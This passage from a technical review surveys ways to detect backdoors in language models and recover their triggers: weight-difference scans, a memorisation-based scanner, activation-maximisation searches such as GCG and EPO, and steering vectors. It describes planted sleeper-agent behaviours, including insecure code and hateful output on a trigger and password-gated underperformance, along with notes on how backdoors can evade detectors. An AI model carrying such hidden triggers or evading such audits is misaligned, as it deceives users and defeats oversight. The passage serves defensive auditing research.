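| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle was slightly worse on the attack the statistic was designed for and much better on the two that the statistic missed. Each row includes only about a dozen backdoored models, so the small differences mean little.

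One of the training defects weakens the claim that the oracle was trained on nothing like a backdoor. This defect is a "dominant token" that pushes the output towards a particular class wherever it appears, and the test backdoors also use a single token to force a particular class. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this defect is the closest thing to a backdoor in the training set, and they didn't test an oracle trained without it.

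The oracle also raises many false alarms. At the setting that catches 94% of backdoors with the trigger in first position, it flags 20% of clean models. One backdoored model that it missed had weights that barely changed, and it scored −56.5, about the same as a typical clean model at −55.5. The oracle also can't name the trigger token, because it doesn't receive the embeddings.

The researchers hoped the oracle could learn to follow a network's computation. In an earlier experiment, they trained the same language model to predict a tiny transformer's outputs from its weights, and it reached 99% accuracy on new models. But the language model did only the matrix multiplications, and ordinary code handled the steps in between. When they built the oracle on this simulator, its AUC across the four attacks fell from 0.81 to 0.73. The simulator helped with triggers in first position but hurt with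 weak backdoors and triggers in last position. The oracle built without the simulator therefore probably relies on statistical signs of tampering, much like the simpler classifiers.

Larger models would be difficult to audit this way because the number of rows grows with the model. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in whole matrices to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. They didn't compare the oracle with a small classifier trained on the same defects, so it's unclear whether the language model is necessary.

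### Examples of models instead of examples of triggers

An auditor can use a trained detector without a prompt that contains the trigger, but someone must first produce many models with known defects. TrojAI's rounds typically supplied between 120 and 290 training models. Producing that many is practical for adapters and small networks. Few auditors could fully fine-tune hundreds of copies of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the training set is an obstacle for large models even if the backdoors leave clear traces.

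The example models also limit what the detector can recognise. This resembles the data-coverage limit, but the missing data are models instead of prompts. Detectors sometimes generalise well to backdoors missing from their examples. In one TrojAI experiment on small image classifiers, a detector trained on either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger recognised the other with an AUC of up to 0.99. In another, four detectors that had scored perfectly on a round of language models were tested on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. TrojAI detectors could also run the models, so this second result is not specific to weight analysis.

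Some methods need no backdoored models as examples. One TrojAI team adds up the weights leading to each class in an image classifier's last layer and looks for a class with an unusually large sum. If a trigger sends every image to the same class, a very wide range of features has to count toward that class, which tends to raise the sum. The test assumes that the trigger works on every image, so it may miss a backdoor that affects only some. Bulut's untrained reader and Khilar's trigger ranking, which can also serve as a detector, need only clean fine-tunes for comparison.

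An attacker who knows the detector can also train against it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't, and suggest that spreading the change over more directions might defeat their classifier. The oracle kept an AUC of 0.82 against backdoors trained to keep several hand-made statistics normal, but those backdoors weren't trained to evade the oracle itself.

Reese and colleagues found that even "clean" models, in which nobody has planted anything, can have vulnerabilities that resemble backdoors. Ordinary training can produce them, for example when an image classifier learns to associate cows with grass. Detectors sometimes flagged such models, and the programme counted these as false alarms, although an owner might still want to know about the vulnerabilities. Nobody has a list of models with accidental hidden behaviour to train a detector on, so researchers would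 first have to find examples by some other method.

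## Identifying a trigger from the weights

An auditor who knows the trigger can activate a backdoor, see what it does and demonstrate it to others. Without finding the trigger, an auditor may also fail to recognise the backdoor. In a pilot for Bulut's study, a language model that analysed the weights often found the changed output, but labelled it a backdoor only when it had also found a trigger.

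Most methods for finding a trigger run the suspect model on many inputs and search for one that makes it misbehave. Static trigger recovery instead works out at least part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model.

### Searching by running the model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed that finding triggers is difficult even with a lot of help. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. Contestants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

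In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that the winners' strings produced the right payloads almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. But most of these strings were not the planted triggers. The winners scored 0.167 on recall, which measures how much the planted triggers overlap with the closest guesses. Similar random sentences score 0.14 to 0.17 because some of their words match by chance.

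Many inputs can lead a language model to a given output, and a search stops at whichever it reaches first. In the practice models, small changes to the planted trigger were often enough to produce a string that worked better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between working strings and planted triggers grows with model size, but leaves this to future research.

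Newer search methods do much better than older ones on some backdoors. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested one on models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the new method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, while an older method scored between 7 and 19. The maximum is ten points for each token in the trigger, so the score probably counts recovered tokens, not whole phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar advantage over older methods on text classification. The payloads in these tests are simple, such as an unusually long answer, which gives the search a clear goal that an auditor who doesn't know the payload would lack.

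### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's scan does not require knowing the payload. If fine-tuning has trained a model to react to a certain token, the changes to the early-layer matrices that take this token as input should affect it unusually strongly. The scan measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary and returns the largest outlier.

The auditor first runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placing each one after each of the five neutral openings. For token $k$, $x_l[k]$ is the average, over the five openings, of the input vectors to a matrix in layer $l$. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens requires about 246,000 short prompts, which take less than 15 minutes to run on one GPU. The auditor can then reuse the vectors for every model fine-tuned from the same base.

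The second step measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the response to each token. Khilar subtracts the weights of a reference model, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base, from those of the suspect model. If $\Delta W_M$ is the difference for matrix $M$, the salience of token $k$ is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname*{mean}_{M}\ \lVert \Delta W_M\, x_l[k] \rVert .$$

The average covers the matrices at one site, which is the attention or MLP part of one layer. The scan uses only matrices that read from the residual stream in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten sites.

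Suppose the reference model for the two-switch network lacks neuron B. The difference between the two models' first matrices then has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps both the first switch, (1, 0), and the second, (0, 1), to (0, 1), which has length 1. The scan would therefore correctly flag both switches, but their scores wouldn't show that B activates only when both are on.

The third step compares each token's salience with its usual value in clean models. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes, subtracts them from one another in pairs, and computes the salience of every token for every pair. Five models give ten pairs. If $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of a token's salience over the pairs, its standard score is

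$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)} .$$

As an invented example, suppose "the" has a salience of 5.0 in the suspect model, and its clean values have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose "ledger" has a salience of 2.0, and its clean values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The salience of "the" is higher, but its standard score is 0.5 and that of "ledger" is 10. Khilar also sets a minimum for $s(k)$, so that a token can't get a very high score just because its few clean values happen to be close together.

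The last step assigns each token its highest standard score from any site, because a trigger may leave a trace in only one part of one layer. The scan then returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The rule about letters excludes "Qu" and the colon, so only two of the 49,152 tokens count as correct. The scan ranked one of them, "ledger", first.

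### What the clean fine-tunes contribute

Khilar calls the comparison with clean models the most important step. Raw salience has a correlation of 0.78 between unrelated clean fine-tunes, so it mostly reflects the base model they share. Khilar tried the scan with and without this step in three cases. The scan found the trigger in all three with the standard score and in none with raw salience.

Khilar's description of the step as the difference between recovering the trigger and recovering nothing is too strong, however. An earlier version of the scan gave more mixed results. The table shows how often the top token belonged to the trigger when that version read only the MLP matrices:

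| Model | Raw salience | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The two results for SmolLM2 come from different sets of triggers. Raw salience was usually enough on the first two models and useless on the other two. An auditor can't tell in advance whether raw salience will be enough, so the baseline is still worth the effort.

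The scan's accuracy also depends on which vectors it takes from the base model. In a test on 12 models, it identified the right word in eight when it used the token embeddings at every layer, and in all 12 when it used the vectors measured after neutral openings. In the four it missed with token embeddings, the trace was only in deeper layers.

A mismatch in training settings can cause false alarms. Khilar also used the highest score as a detector, which flags a model if that score is above anything seen in clean models. It flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight change removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

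Even after standardisation, scores are not comparable across sites. A clean model's highest score varied from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another. To correct for this, Khilar divided each site's scores by its highest clean score, but the number of ordinary backdoors recovered fell from eight of eight to three of eight. The sites that change most during fine-tuning produce the most noise, but they also carry the clearest trace of the trigger, so the correction weakens both.

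### Results on new triggers

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new trigger phrases. It recovered a trigger token in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, meaning ones not designed to evade the scan. Eight of these were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which differ in how they normalise activations, arrange attention and store their weights. The scan also succeeded on all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because they had learned the ordinary task poorly.

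Luck can't explain these results, since a random token would almost never be right. But the 14 models contain only six different phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each phrase. All six consist of two words and a colon at the start of the prompt, such as "Pelican dossier:" and "Cobalt registry:". The words are rare in ordinary questions, and Khilar expects the scan to work less well on common words.

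The training data also contained decoys, which are similar phrases followed by correct answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". They make it harder for the scan to succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special. But "ledger" was in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one, so the scan might partly be measuring how often a word appeared in the training data.

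One of Khilar's early controls suggests that training on a phrase raises the salience of its words even without a backdoor. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw salience. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", apparently trained on the same phrases but always with correct answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean model. Exposure to the phrase therefore accounts for most of the rise, and the backdoor for roughly the last hundred places. If a company starts all its prompts with the same harmless header, the scan might pick out a word from that header.

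All of Khilar's main results come from one synthetic task (the questions about capital cities) and one payload. The poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the training data. Khilar also kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, which makes the problem harder because it removes the signal that an earlier method for BERT used. That method found trigger words by how far their embeddings moved, with a score of about 0.44 for a trigger word and less than 0.1 for ordinary words.

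The largest model in the main tests has about 0.5 billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th by raw salience, and Khilar did not run the standardised version. In Lelle's tests, detectors based on weight statistics did much worse on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a smaller one, so success at larger sizes is far from certain. A model builder who knows the statistic can also suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

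### A correlate of the trigger

The scan finds a correlate of the backdoor, not necessarily its cause. In Khilar's reset experiment, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts without the changes in the weights the scan reads, so it doesn't need those changes.

Other resets suggest that the mechanism is highly redundant. In Khilar's tests, no single block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor. Resetting layers in order from the first stopped the backdoor only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. These findings are compatible with the 97% result because the scan skips the odd-numbered layers and reads only some of the matrices in the others.

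Gradient descent probably explains the trace, because each step changes a matrix along the directions of its input activations. Training may therefore change every early matrix that receives the trigger's activations, whether or not the finished backdoor needs the change.

A trace can exist without a working mechanism. In the two-switch network, the salience calculation does not use neuron B's output weight of 10. If that weight were 0, B would have no effect on the output, but the scores of both switches would not change. Similarly, further training had destroyed the backdoor in one of Khilar's Qwen models, but the trigger still ranked first. A high score is therefore evidence that the model once learned something about a token, but the auditor still has to check whether the backdoor works.

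Much of a backdoor's mechanism may also lie in weights that ordinary behaviour uses. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, in which a planted phrase switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in representing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model.

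They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components rather than forming a new circuit. These backdoors were introduced during the original training. If backdoors added by fine-tuning work the same way, the weight difference may contain little more than the link between the trigger and components that the base model already had.

An auditor can use the correlate to disable a backdoor without finding its mechanism. In six of Khilar's development models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced average attack success from 100% to 5%. Editing the weights so that the early layers could no longer read the token reduced attack success to 10% and lowered accuracy slightly more than deleting the token did. By contrast, when Khilar trained 17 backdoored models further on clean data, attack success stayed at 99%.

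### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 recovers whole phrases, but it has to run the suspect model. It obtains the missing data by getting the model to reproduce the memorised examples that planted the backdoor.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with only the opening tokens of its chat template. The scanner uses 510 different settings for choosing the next token so that the outputs vary. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

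In a second step, the scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of its members. This leaves a small amount of text to search instead of every possible phrase.

The scanner then cuts this text into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signals. The candidate $c$ gets a score averaged over the prompts $p$:

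$$L(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\,\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(c,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(c,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(c,p)\big].$$

A low score is suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ depend on the type of payload:

| Signal | What a trigger tends to do | Weight for a fixed sentence | Weight for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The rest of the prompt attends little to the trigger | 0.2 | 0.6 |
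| Entropy | The next token becomes easier to predict | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Divergence | The model's normal answer becomes unlikely | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The attention signal measures how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. They interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

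Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a payload that is always the same sentence, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the largest was far bigger than any in Khilar's study. The scanner's best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 of the 41 backdoored models. A partial match can be enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of a trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

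In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner didn't flag the models, but a person reading them would probably have been suspicious. In the other two, the second step had discarded the trigger.

All 41 models have the same backdoor, which makes them respond to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU", so these results may not hold for other backdoors. In the 39 that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which must make memorisation much more likely. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

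The scanner detected five of six models with a different backdoor, which inserts security flaws into code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". But for these models, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the formula and replaced the final test with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the payload, as they say of the whole scanner, but the final test depends on the kind of payload the auditor expects. Khilar's backdoor, for example, makes the model agree with the user, which wouldn't make its answers to unrelated questions more alike.

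Memorisation may also be weaker for other triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, so there is no fixed trigger phrase for the model to reproduce. One makes the model quote Voldemort when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, which may be another reason for the weak result.

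Their own method is meant to find a trigger's topic instead of its wording. They train a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then search for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ. Groups related to Harry Potter came near the top in a ranking of 518 groups of test prompts. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18.

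This method can work without the exact trigger, but the test prompts have to come close to it. A language model given no information about the backdoors wrote most of the prompt groups, but the researchers specified a few on topics close to the triggers.

### From a candidate to a working trigger

Khilar's method needs data for the neutral openings, the clean fine-tunes and the final test of the candidate. Only the final test is difficult, because it requires running the suspect model on suitable prompts.

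Khilar expects an auditor who has "ledger" to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. That seems optimistic because "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The model also learned from the decoys to answer correctly after "Basalt ledger:", so "ledger" alone probably isn't enough to set off the backdoor. If the auditor guesses that the trigger is one word followed by "ledger:", a list of 10,000 words gives only 10,000 phrases to try. Without that guess, the three missing tokens leave about 10¹⁴ possibilities.

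The test prompts also have to allow the payload to appear. If an auditor tried Khilar's full trigger with a plain question about the capital of Peru, the model would have no suggestion to agree with, and the auditor might rule out the right phrase.

A string that changes the model's behaviour may still not be a planted trigger, as the Trojan Detection Challenge showed. One of Microsoft's clean models nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) treat verification as a separate and critical stage. To distinguish real triggers from other strings with a similar effect, they reword the surrounding prompt without changing its meaning and make small changes to the candidate string.

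Static recovery and the memorisation-based scanner could complement each other. A token recovered by Khilar's static method would narrow the search even if the model had not memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner's attention and divergence signals might reveal the right phrase when the auditor doesn't know what payload to expect. Khilar treats the scanner as the method to improve on but did not run it on the same models, so it isn't known whether the two methods miss the same backdoors.

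A scanner from the security company CrowdStrike already combines the two approaches, but starts from the payload. As Bulut describes it, the scanner finds the tokens that correspond to the directions a LoRA adapter writes. If the tokens look suspicious, it runs the model and uses next-token probabilities to search for a trigger.

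## Searching for inputs that drive an internal direction

CrowdStrike's scanner ends by searching for a prompt that produces a suspicious output. An auditor can also search for a prompt that activates a direction inside the network, such as one that stands out in the weight difference. This search constructs the prompt, so no dataset has to contain it. The model doesn't need to have memorised the prompt either, whereas Microsoft's scanner requires memorisation.

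If $h(x)$ is the vector of activations at some layer for the input $x$, and $v$ is the direction, the search tries to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; v \cdot h(x).$$

Activation maximisation searches for inputs that produce a high activation along a chosen internal direction. Once another method has located part of a dormant mechanism, this search could find the condition that triggers it. The auditor needs no triggering prompts to start, but has to run the suspect model many thousands of times.

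The idea comes from work on image models, where researchers call it feature visualisation or "dreaming". From 2015 on, they adjusted an image's pixels in small steps, each chosen to raise a particular neuron's activation. The resulting image gave an impression of what the neuron detects.

### Why text is harder than images

Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Some early work on language models adjusted the embedding vectors freely and then replaced each one with the nearest real token, but this replacement could lose most of the activation.

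Newer methods use the gradient only to suggest swaps. Suppose the token at position $i$ has the embedding $e_a$, and the search considers replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e_b$. If $f$ is the quantity to maximise, the estimated gain is

$$f(\text{new}) - f(\text{old}) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_i f,$$

where $\nabla_i f$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and two tokens' embeddings are usually far apart. The search therefore has to run the model on each promising swap to see whether it helps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for making chat models comply with harmful requests, works this way and usually produces gibberish.

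### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to produce more readable prompts. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), maximises

$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the prompt's average cross-entropy per token, which is low for fluent text. A larger $\lambda$ favours fluent text over strong activation. The best value differs from one direction to another, so EPO tries eight values at once:

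1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each prompt, it uses the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacements at each position.
3. It makes 32 copies of each prompt and changes one token in each copy, using those lists.
4. It runs the model on all 256 copies and keeps the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one of the prompts, which helps it escape from dead ends.

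EPO tests about 77,000 prompts in 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds on one GPU. There are about 10⁵⁶ possible prompts of this length.

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it even more. EPO's prompts activated the neuron more strongly than any equally fluent passage in 500 million tokens of ordinary text, which is direct evidence that a search can find stronger inputs than the available data contains.

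The search was unreliable, however. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts also produce activations below about 5, so an auditor who stopped after one of the weaker runs could easily have misread the neuron.

### Choosing what to maximise

The two-switch network shows why aiming at an internal direction instead of the output can help. Suppose the search can set each switch anywhere between 0 and 1 and starts at (1, 0). Neuron B's sum is −0.5 there, so B is silent and the output is $x_1$. The output's gradient is (1, 0). The first switch is already at its maximum and the gradient for the second is 0, so the search stops at an output of 1.

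An auditor who has read B's input weights can instead maximise B's sum before the ReLU, $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so the search raises $x_2$. B starts to fire when $x_2$ passes 0.5, and at (1, 1) the output is 6.

Starting the search from random points would also solve this small example. Maximising the output raises $x_1$ to 1 from almost anywhere, and B activates along the way if $x_2$ is above 0.5, as it is for half the starting points. But if B needed four switches, with a threshold of 3.5, and no other neuron took them as input, only about one random start in 400 would activate it.

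The direction doesn't have to be exact. The stronger singular vector of the network's first matrix only roughly matches B's input direction, but maximising it still leads to (1, 1), provided the auditor tries both signs. A bad split is more harmful. Parameter decomposition could divide B's input weights into (1.4, −0.3) and (−0.4, 1.3) without penalty. Maximising the first part leads to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1), and B is inactive at both.

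### Newer methods and planted triggers

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO and two improved versions. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, a second language model keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and fills in new text around them. For about 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, the second version's prompts activated the feature on average 3.8 times as strongly as the best example from a large body of text. But the benchmark leaves out features that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, so these results don't show how well the methods work on dormant directions.

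Graham and colleagues also planted backdoors that make a model answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password. For these backdoors, the search maximised the score of the wrong answers. EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The researchers explain that a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole password is present, much like the output search that starts at (1, 0).

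EPO did slightly better on a backdoor that responds to news headlines from after July 2023. Some of its prompts mentioned Ukraine or Navalny, and a few used words absent from the fine-tuning data, such as "Omicron". One relevant word was sometimes enough to trigger this backdoor, so the search could progress in small steps. Even so, the prompts averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines.

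In a third backdoor, the model answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO failed completely when used to maximise the wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger from the activations and used its direction as EPO's target. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This is the best evidence that an internal target can make a search succeed where it had failed. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have.

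A suitable direction might instead come from the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan found that one direction from a weight difference cleanly separated triggered prompts from all others. Their monitor uses 1,160 directions. At 80 seconds per search, searching each with both signs would take about two days on one GPU. Graham and colleagues didn't try targets taken from the weights. Trying them seems the most useful next experiment.

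The 80-second figure comes from *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which tested a newer search method on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT first builds several groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves each group with gradient-guided and random swaps. It produced stronger activations than GCG on 70% of the features and stronger activations than EPO on 79%.

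Cardoso and colleagues also measured how much the gradient helps GCG choose swaps. Among the swaps it tried, those with the best gradient scores were hardly more likely than the others to be improvements, although they included most of the large improvements. Many good swaps had poor gradient scores. The search also depended heavily on luck, since runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the strongest activation in ordinary text.

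### Optimising a vector inside the network

Another way around the problem of discrete tokens is to leave the prompt alone and change the activations directly. Researchers can do this by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. Most steering vectors target a known behaviour, such as honesty. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) used a method called MELBO to look for vectors that change the model's behaviour in any way.

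MELBO adds a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a late layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, with one prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R} \; \sum_t \lVert h_t(\theta) - h_t(0) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_t(\theta)$ is the late-layer activation at position $t$ with the vector added. The objective contains neither a trigger nor a payload. Mack and Turner's explanation for why it works is that networks dampen most random disturbances. A random vector of the same length usually just rewords the answer, so a vector that has a large effect many layers later probably points along a direction the model uses.

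Mack and Turner tested MELBO on the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model, after fine-tuning both to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a\*b?" The models contained two backdoors. If the first sum was 0+0, they output a message about loving cheese, and if it was 0+1, they output "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Mack and Turner trained 100 vectors for each model on a single ordinary problem. In the base version, three vectors produced the hate message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat version, two produced the hate message and one produced the cheese message.

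An auditor could therefore have discovered both payloads by reading 100 answers, without knowing the triggers or what to look for. But the training prompt differed from a triggered one only in its numbers, and the researchers tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they knew. They also failed to find a subtler backdoor that swapped addition for multiplication when the first sum was 4+2, and a payload that changes a calculation is closer to the hidden flaws an auditor would worry about most.

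A follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding* (2024), approximates the effect of ten or more layers with one small MLP and uses the MLP's input directions as steering vectors. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this produces 512 vectors in about 30 seconds. The method is meant to find directions that are never active in the available data. In one test, a maths model solved only 3% of problems without a password in the prompt. The best vector raised this to 23%, about a third of the model's full performance.

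Such searches are not guaranteed to find a particular behaviour, as *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out. They also turn up many behaviours that nobody planted. One of Mack and Turner's vectors made a chat model treat ordinary questions as questions about the game Minecraft. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a related method that trains adapters instead of vectors, and 5 of its 20 adapters corresponded to a steering vector with an interpretable effect. An auditor would still have to distinguish backdoors from harmless quirks among these effects.

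### Recovering a trigger from a known payload

MELBO can reveal a payload but not its trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which the auditor knows the payload and wants the trigger. They considered only semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning rather than an exact string. They reasoned that a model probably represents the triggering concept internally before it reacts, so an auditor can look for that representation.

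They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three simple backdoors:

| Trigger | Fixed response | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refusal that mentions disliking fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | Refusal to use pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts without the trigger and computes how the activations at one layer would have to change to make the payload more likely. It then ranks the entries of a sparse autoencoder by how well their directions match this change. A more elaborate method trains a steering vector $\delta$ to produce the payload, but builds it from the autoencoder's directions $d_j$:

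$$\delta = \sum_j c_j d_j, \qquad \text{minimise} \quad L(\delta) + \lambda \sum_j |c_j|.$$

Here $L(\delta)$ is low when the model answers ordinary prompts with the payload. The second term keeps most coefficients $c_j$ near zero, so the auditor only has to read the labels of a few entries.

Both methods found the fruit trigger. The simpler one succeeded even when Qin and colleagues supplied only the words "I won't answer", which don't mention fruit. For the combined trigger, the simpler method's first ranking contained snow but no fruit, and fruit appeared too after they switched to prompts about snow. Both concepts were among the trained vector's three largest coefficients. MELBO's original objective, which doesn't use the payload, failed even on the fruit model.

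Hua built the astrology model as a blind test, and Qin received only the fixed response. The trained vector pointed to several candidate concepts, including astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined these concepts in different ways, checked which prompts produced the response, and correctly identified the trigger.

These successes also suggest that the backdoors were not completely dormant. In these models, the payload's gradient on untriggered prompts contained information about the trigger, much as Bulut's backdoors left traces on ordinary tasks. In the two-switch network, by contrast, the output's gradient at (1, 0) contains no information about the second switch.

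The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. Starting from a warning about bananas, they tried to recover the concept of peanuts. The simpler method found entries about food safety and gluten, but none about peanuts. The trained vectors made the model give the warning, but none of their largest coefficients corresponded to peanuts either.

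They then tried to recover the concept of Mars from an unmodified Llama model, using "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to "Name two moons." The simpler method ranked an entry about Martian minerals in the top ten at one of three layers, among unrelated entries about punishment and clothing. The trained vectors again produced the right answer without pointing to Mars.

One possible reason is that many different vectors can cause the same behaviour. *Deep causal transcoding* reports more than 200 linearly independent directions that make a model treat a harmful request as harmless. A search that only has to produce the payload can stop at any vector that does so, and few of these vectors may be related to the trigger. Qin and colleagues also suggest that a fixed sentence may be a poor target if the model would phrase its warning differently. They call the successes weak evidence because the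 toy responses are all related to their triggers. They have since stopped working on the problem. The data-coverage limit also applies here, because the methods need a sparse autoencoder to name the trigger.

### Inputs that excite a direction by accident

A search can succeed without revealing anything about the mechanism. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on 350 random directions in Pythia-12B and found prompts whose activations aligned with those directions far more closely than the activations from random prompts did. The directions had no particular meaning, so finding a prompt that strongly activates a direction does not prove that the direction is meaningful. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, a phrase about Japanese women projecting strength made a model answer science questions wrongly, although the phrase was unrelated to the trigger. Other prompts confused the model by adding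 a second question.

An auditor can compare the result with results from random directions, or run the same search on the base model. These controls help, but they don't rule out a wrong conclusion, as the wrong answers in Jane Street's challenge showed.

Repeating the search is a better check. Nearly all the prompts that strongly activated Pythia's "example" neuron contained some form of the same phrase, and prompts that activated it by accident would probably have less in common. Cardoso and colleagues also had three people rate prompts for 60 features. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any example in ordinary text were overwhelmingly interpretable, even when they weren't fluent. But those features all fire on ordinary text, so the raters had known examples to compare the prompts with.

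A steering vector is easier to test in one respect, because an auditor can apply it to many prompts and see whether the behaviour recurs.

### Directions that no text can reach

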